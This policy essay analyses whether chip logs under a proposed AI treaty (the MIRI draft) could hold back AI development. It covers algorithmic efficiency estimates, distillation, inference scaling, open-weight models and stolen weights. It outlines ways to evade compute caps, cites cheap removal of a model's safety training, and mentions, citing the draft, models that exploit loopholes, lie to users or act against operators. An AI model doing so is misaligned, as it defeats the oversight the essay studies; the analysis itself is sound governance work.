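*Algorithmic progress* usually means the fall in the training FLOP needed to reach a fixed capability. If a model needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain exam score last year, and a new one needs 3 × 10²⁴, the requirement has fallen threefold. Because the same amount of compute now achieves more, a developer that never exceeds a fixed cap on training FLOP can keep producing more capable models.

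The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which policy papers often round to threefold. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly fall of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

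The falling price of a given benchmark score depends partly on chip costs and sellers' profit margins, whereas a treaty cap counts training operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study that tried to remove these influences by looking only at open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices. The study still found about a threefold annual improvement. This is close to the estimate for training, but it measures the efficiency of running models, so a verifier could not use it to set a training cap.

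### Why the newest estimates disagree

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests, falls between them. So does Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), in which Ho reviews the evidence, including his own study. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to need only 10²⁵.

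| Source | Annual fall in required FLOP | What the estimate covers | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Training compute for a given overall capability | 1.3 years |
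| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | All training, including better data | 1 year |
| MIRI | 20-fold expected over the next year (80% interval 2 to 200) | Catching up with capabilities that other models already have | 9 months |

Much of the disagreement about the rate of algorithmic progress is over what to count. Gundlach leaves out improvements in data, which may account for most of the progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that developers have gained most from replacing raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text, though he relies on experience rather than detailed measurements. Ho finds the idea plausible. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and Ho doubts that the modest differences in their design could explain so large a gain.

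MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures *catch-up progress*. The analysis tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute required fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the levels. The "secret sauce" study, by contrast, attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs. Over the whole period it covered, shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, while the compute needed for some modest capabilities fell up to 8,000-fold.

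The gains from better algorithms also depend on the size of the training run. Ho's 2024 study implied a total gain of 22,000-fold since 2012, but Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100-fold at small scales. They attribute most of the rest to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more in larger runs. If they are right, much of the measured progress came from building larger clusters. But they extrapolated their results to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸.

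All of these figures rest on weak data. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and some tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Ho also accepts that his 2024 study wrongly treated all developers as equally efficient, and that correcting this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. The rate may also differ between skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores attainable with a given amount of initial training. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models still held for newer ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising.

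The catch-up rate matters most for a treaty, because a cheater only needs to reproduce a capability that the parties already consider dangerous. Estimates of this rate are also the highest. A treaty designer could reasonably plan for threefold a year, but should have a procedure ready in case the true rate is tenfold or more.

### The effect on inspections and cluster limits

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3).

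With the world's present stock of chips, catching the run would then take about 131,000 inspections a year instead of 13,000. Similarly, Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100s, catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 60 inspections a year, while catching one of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 771.

If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about 12 times as large after 2.1 years, and the verifier will need roughly 1.6 million inspections. If each inspector does 1,000 a year, that will take 1,600 inspectors.

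Limits on unmonitored clusters also have to shrink to give the same protection. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to five after one year and to one after two. After a little over four years, a single gaming card such as the RTX 4090 could do what 16 H100s can do today. The limit could fall more slowly if new methods help small runs less than large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer does.

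### Distillation and synthetic data

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the computing, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the student would need about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's cap. The ratio may not hold for such a teacher, because DistilBERT is a small language model from years ago. Ansari also lists distillation among the ways to get around the compute thresholds in current laws.

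A treaty could try to close this gap by adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's, but the verifier would then have to establish where the training text came from. If the prover admits that a particular model wrote it, the verifier can re-run a sample of the requests. If the prover says that people wrote it, the claim is hard to disprove. The prover could also have collected the text through ordinary customer accounts with a foreign AI company, so that its own chips would have no record of the teacher. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

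Further training of existing models is a related problem. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft therefore sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for additional training of models that predate the agreement. Sixteen unmonitored H100s running at half their peak speed would reach that cap in about five months.

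*Synthetic data* is training material that a model produces, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. A list of approved techniques gives little protection against it, because a developer can train a better model by using familiar methods on better text. But generating a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If this inference ran on logged chips, it would have to appear in the record, and the verifier could ask where the outputs went. Once the dataset exists, though, the prover can copy it to an unlogged site and use it in any number of runs.

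### Biological data

For some models, the kind of data may matter more than the amount of computing. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA. Sastry and colleagues reported in early 2024 that no publicly known model met the general threshold, while one appeared to meet the biological one. Another order revoked these rules in January 2025.

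A hundred H100s at half speed would reach 10²³ FLOP in 23 days. An operation counter could measure such a run, but it does not record what the data represent, so the verifier would also need the training transcript to determine which threshold applied. Even with the transcript, a threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data leaves a loophole. A developer could mix in slightly more ordinary text than biological data, which would roughly double the computing but move the model into the general category. A rule based on the absolute amount of biological data would be harder to evade.

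Governments could instead restrict access to the most dangerous biological data. This could work for unpublished results held by a few laboratories, but it would do little about sequences that researchers around the world have already downloaded. It would also slow the medical research that scientists collected the data for.

### Lowering the thresholds

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the cap at the same rate. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall after one year to about 3.3 × 10²³, close to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. After 4.2 years it would reach 10²², the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval.

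Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Monitoring medium-sized runs would help the technical body notice progress made despite the bans.

Updating the threshold works best if algorithmic progress is gradual. According to an estimate cited in the draft, the transformer alone cut the required computing 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress in one step. A state that discovered something similar in secret would have no reason to tell the technical body that its threshold was out of date.

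Existing laws face pressure to raise their thresholds instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because frontier runs keep growing and more models exceed the current one. Raising the threshold makes sense for a law meant to single out the largest models, but a treaty meant to keep a certain capability out of reach has to lower its threshold, and so regulate more universities and small companies every year.

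### Whether large compute owners stay ahead

A more reassuring argument, made by Pilz, Heim and Brown in 2023, is that a better algorithm helps everyone but benefits the owners of the most computing power first, because they can apply it at the largest scale. Governments that watch the largest clusters would see a new capability there before it spread to smaller developers, and would have time to prepare.

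Faster progress shortens the warning. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would reach the same capability about 4.2 years later if progress is threefold a year, 2 years later if it is tenfold, and 1.5 years later if it is 20-fold. These figures assume that both developers use equally good methods, but the "secret sauce" study found 61-fold differences, so a small developer with excellent methods could be much closer behind.

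Historical evidence mostly supports the argument. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3 had large amounts of computing power or grants from those who did. Shavit similarly expects the runs of greatest concern to stay near the frontier, where a few inspections can catch them. But a treaty that caps training would stop the owners of large clusters from using their advantage to reach each capability first, and a cheater with a small cluster and a better algorithm could overtake them without warning.

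A compute cap might also slow progress itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which new algorithms help only if training compute grows with them. In that case, capabilities would eventually stagnate once compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. This is the best technical argument that a compute cap could last. The paper also gives a reason to doubt it. Researchers may have found methods that suit large clusters because they were building large clusters, and a cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

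### Restricting research

If neither lower thresholds nor the head start of large owners is enough, states could try to stop the research that lowers the compute requirement. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett, who works at MIRI, also co-wrote the draft treaty.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of research:

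- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would class each topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled topics. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate models, would remain legal.

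To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is manageable if there are few researchers to cover. The draft estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would take about 45 interviewers, each seeing one person every working day. It would be harder to cover the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions who know the basics.

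Interviews could expose a large programme, since a government would struggle to move hundreds of well-known researchers into secret work unnoticed. The draft acknowledges that they are much less effective against a few people with ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state with classified laboratories might be unable to prove that no forbidden work goes on there.

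Precedents for controlling knowledge are mixed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. It is still unsettled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it. After the Cold War, an international centre took a gentler approach to keeping experts out of secret programmes by paying former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work. The MIRI draft cites as a precedent the rules that treated encryption as a military export until 1996, while Sastry and colleagues cite the attempt to restrict RSA encryption as a warning.

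The draft's proposals would have considerable drawbacks. Researchers would have to answer to foreign officials about their work and careers, although Sastry and colleagues argue that privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit how far governments can control talent. Inspectors could see medical records and trade secrets in training data, though the draft would log their access and forbid them to take any data away. The research ban would also hold back science, because a more efficient training method can help a model that predicts protein structures as much as one that writes code. The draft calls research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defends this one only on the grounds that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A government that considers the danger smaller has good reason to reject the proposals.

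Inspectors will also learn less from interviews as AI systems take over research from people. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can do the work. Research by AI runs on chips, so logs could help track it, but only if they covered even the small clusters that can run such a model.

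## Catastrophic risks that a complete and accurate log would miss

Even if every AI chip covered by a treaty kept a complete and accurate log, and inspectors could check any entry, AI could still cause a catastrophe through work that looks permitted in the log, work on hardware too small for the treaty to cover, or a model that obeys every rule. The MIRI draft lists several dangers that might lead governments to slow AI development, including large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, wars that start because AI has undermined deterrence, police states that rely on AI surveillance, and AI systems that permanently take control away from humans.

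### Inference inside a training run

Verifying a treaty that restricts training but not inference requires telling the two apart. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because it alternates between generating attempts at a set of tasks and adjusting the model's weights according to the attempts' scores. Generating the attempts is inference, and it runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper cites measurements in which this step took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each cycle. In the paper's own tests, it took 49%, or 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning.

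Reinforcement learning can also take up most of a project's computing. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that training a Cantonese language model took 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 327 for the other main stages combined, although the project started from an existing model.

These shares of time overstate generation's share of the FLOP. Chips generate text slowly because they keep fetching the weights from memory, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If every attempt is used in an update, generation accounts for about a quarter of the FLOP.

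Generation takes a larger share of the compute if the developer discards many attempts. One common method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same score, and those attempts can be discarded. Suppose a developer trains on one attempt in ten, with weight updates taking 9 × 10²³ FLOP and generation another 3 × 10²⁴. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the run is legal if only the updates count as training, but it is nearly four times over the cap if generation counts too. The log would record both accurately, so the treaty has to define what counts.

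That definition is hard to apply when the same work also serves customers. A company could answer programming questions for paying users in March, keep the answers that worked, and train on them in June. The log for March would correctly show an approved model serving the public. The treaty could count any inference whose outputs go into a training run, and require the developer to trace its training data to the logged jobs that produced it. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring a declared training history for any model used in large-scale inference.

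The weight updates should be easier to recognise. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, a single update could remain visible in a chip's physical signals even when inference ran before and after it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier may be less reliable for reinforcement learning, which is not among the kinds of training they list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that monitoring changes to the weights in memory could be feasible within three years.

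However, some chips in a reinforcement learning run may never change the model weights they hold. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a system that trains a small model to suggest ideas, which a separate model uses to write answers. In a typical cycle of about 413 seconds, writing and judging the answers took about 385 seconds, and updating the small model took about 10. If the developer ran the answering model on separate chips, the logs from those chips would look like those of an ordinary chatbot service.

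### Longer reasoning without more training

A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing for each task. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough rule for the effect:

equivalent training FLOP = actual training FLOP × (increase in inference)^0.7

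A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, just within the MIRI draft's cap, would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it used 10,000 times the usual inference. The log would record no training after the original run.

Spending 10,000 times the usual compute on a few important tasks takes little hardware. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, so 10,000 times as much is 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could do that in about four minutes at half their peak speed. Text generation usually runs well below half of peak, but even at 5% the chips could handle about 35 such tasks a day.

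The rule does not hold everywhere. Ord notes that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of computing, and that the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. But OpenAI had already demonstrated a model, o3, that made use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model. Long reasoning also limits how widely anyone can use the extra capability. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

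A developer could then train the improved performance back into the model. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program used its model thousands of times to search through possible moves, played 25,000 games this way, and then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved model made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. Ord thinks a similar method might produce explosive growth in the abilities of language models. The log would show long periods of inference separated by short training jobs, and the verifier would have to add them all up to see how large the programme was.

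Current laws offer little guidance. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules all set thresholds for training and none for inference. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that have learned to use long reasoning, but warns that it would be more complicated to apply. A treaty could also limit the computing used for each request. An operator could evade that limit by splitting a task into several requests, so inspectors would have to look for related ones. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

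### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so no treaty can recall these models once they are released. Some of them, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, already exceed the cap in the MIRI draft.

The newest open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its overall score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

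The gap seems to be larger in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions but only four to six on public tests, so public tests may make open models look stronger than they are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

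A user can remove an open model's safeguards with very little computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. For a model with 70 billion parameters, five passes through ten examples of 500 tokens each would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or ten seconds on one H100. That is about a ten-millionth of the MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models. If the user rented a logged chip, the log would show a tiny fine-tuning job like thousands of others, and if they used a private computer, there would be no log entry.

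Some open models barely need this treatment. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. According to Epoch AI, its successor, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

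The best time to prevent such misuse is before a model is released. A treaty could require developers to test each new model with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the weights if the model gave serious help with an attack. For models already in circulation, governments can only make the targets harder to attack, for instance by delivering security fixes faster.

### Stolen weights and specialised models

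A thief who copies a closed model's weights can turn it into an open one. Network taps might record a large file leaving a data centre, but the log would not show an employee carrying the weights out on a disk. The thief could then run the model on consumer graphics cards because, as Shavit points out, inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 42 such cards with 24 gigabytes each, or 11 if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

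Protecting the weights is therefore at least as important as logging the chips that produced them. Shavit suggests that regulators could make approval of a large training run depend on the developer's security against theft. Ord argues that theft is less worrying if the best results require a lot of inference, because the thief still has to pay for the computing.

Specialised models may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Shavit says developers can often achieve a narrow capability with far less computing than a general model needs, and cites work on a model that generates working proteins. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about two weeks to reach the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. A biological model of that size could therefore go unrecorded even if everyone complied with the treaty.

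A design on a computer has to be made into a physical substance before it can hurt anyone. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and screen the requested sequences for parts of dangerous organisms. These checks protect against designs from any model, whether or not a log recorded its training, but they work less well if some suppliers do not screen or if the attacker can make DNA without a supplier.

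### Approved models that cause harm

An approved model may have harmful goals that nobody has noticed. The verifier can use the log to prove which weights produced an output, and can run them again, but nobody can read a model's goals from hundreds of billions of numbers. The MIRI draft points out that current models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If such a model began to act against its operators, a log of inputs and outputs would help investigators work out what had happened, and might give an early warning if someone reviewed it continuously.

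The standard pre-deployment tests that Cankaya suggested could reveal some harmful goals. Shavit proposes that regulators could also order a developer to make a model safer before using it. Today, according to Ansari's review of hardware mechanisms, Britain's AISI tests models before release by agreement with the developers and has no legal power to require the tests. Tests also cover only the situations that the testers think of, so passing them cannot guarantee that a model is safe.

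The danger may instead come from a government that owns the chips and uses an approved model to read its citizens' private messages. A model with ten billion parameters could read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people on about 46 H100s running at half speed. The amount of computing would look like that of a modest business service. The inputs and outputs would reveal the surveillance, but if the treaty limits only training, the government would not be breaking it and inspectors would have no reason to examine them.

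People who work on such a project know its purpose, so protecting whistleblowers is especially useful here. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, legal support and rewards. They cite a US programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A government that spies on its citizens is unlikely to fund such a scheme, so other countries would have to offer the rewards and a safe place to live. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with staff, in case their employer prevents them from contacting inspectors.

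An army could also train a model within the cap and use it to plan attacks, and it would have strong reasons to hide the model's inputs and outputs from a rival's inspectors. Weapons can also carry small models on processors that keep no log. Shavit mentions image-recognition models in terrorists' drones as an example of serious harm from small-scale training. States would need separate rules for weapons, such as a requirement that humans make certain decisions. Inspectors could check the software in some weapons against approved hashes, as Mittelsteadt proposed, but only if armies gave them access.

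### What the log shows about each risk

The table assumes a log that records inputs and outputs as well as weights and FLOP. A simpler log would show less.

| Risk | Does the log show it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model above the cap on logged chips | Directly | The records identify the weights and the FLOP behind them |
| Reinforcement learning that uses customers' requests | Partly | The updates are visible, but the requests look like ordinary service until someone traces where the answers went |
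| Long reasoning by a model below the cap | Partly | The log shows how much computing each request used, but not whether the result was dangerous |
| Removing the safeguards from an open model | Not at all on private computers | A logged chip would record the job, but it would look like ordinary fine-tuning |
| Running stolen weights | Not at all on consumer hardware | Taps may record the theft if the weights leave over the network |
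| Training a small biological model | Not at all on exempt chips | The run needs too little computing to require a log |
| An approved model with harmful goals | Partly | The log shows what the model did, but not what it would do in new situations |
| Surveillance or repression by the model's owner | Partly | The inputs and outputs reveal it, if the treaty lets inspectors read them |
| Military use | Partly in data centres, not at all in weapons | Armies will resist disclosure, and processors in weapons keep no log |
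| Economic disruption from rapid automation | Not at all | The log measures computing, and its effect on jobs depends on what employers do |

### Whether catching the largest runs buys time

A log that misses so much could still be worth having if dangerous capabilities keep appearing first in the largest training runs, as Shavit expects. He cites research in which only the largest models became able to solve problems by writing out a chain of reasoning, and notes that the leading companies keep investing in larger clusters. He also acknowledges that researchers disagree intensely about how long large-scale training will remain necessary.

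The lag between closed and open-weight models supports Shavit's view, since the public could use each level of performance in a closed model months before anyone could download it. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A treaty might extend that time. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

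Other evidence suggests that the delay may be short or may not occur. Shavit also cites work that taught small models to reason, so an ability that first appears in a large model is not necessarily limited to large models for long. According to AISI's figures, the delay in cybersecurity has shrunk by about a third. Someone could also use 10,000 times the usual inference to reach the next level of capability on a few tasks before anyone had trained a larger model. A specialised biological model may never have a larger predecessor to serve as a warning.

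The case for buying time is therefore stronger for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. The value of a delay also depends on what people need the time for. Software companies can fix many security flaws in six months, but the MIRI draft allows for a halt of decades while researchers learn how to make superintelligent AI safe.
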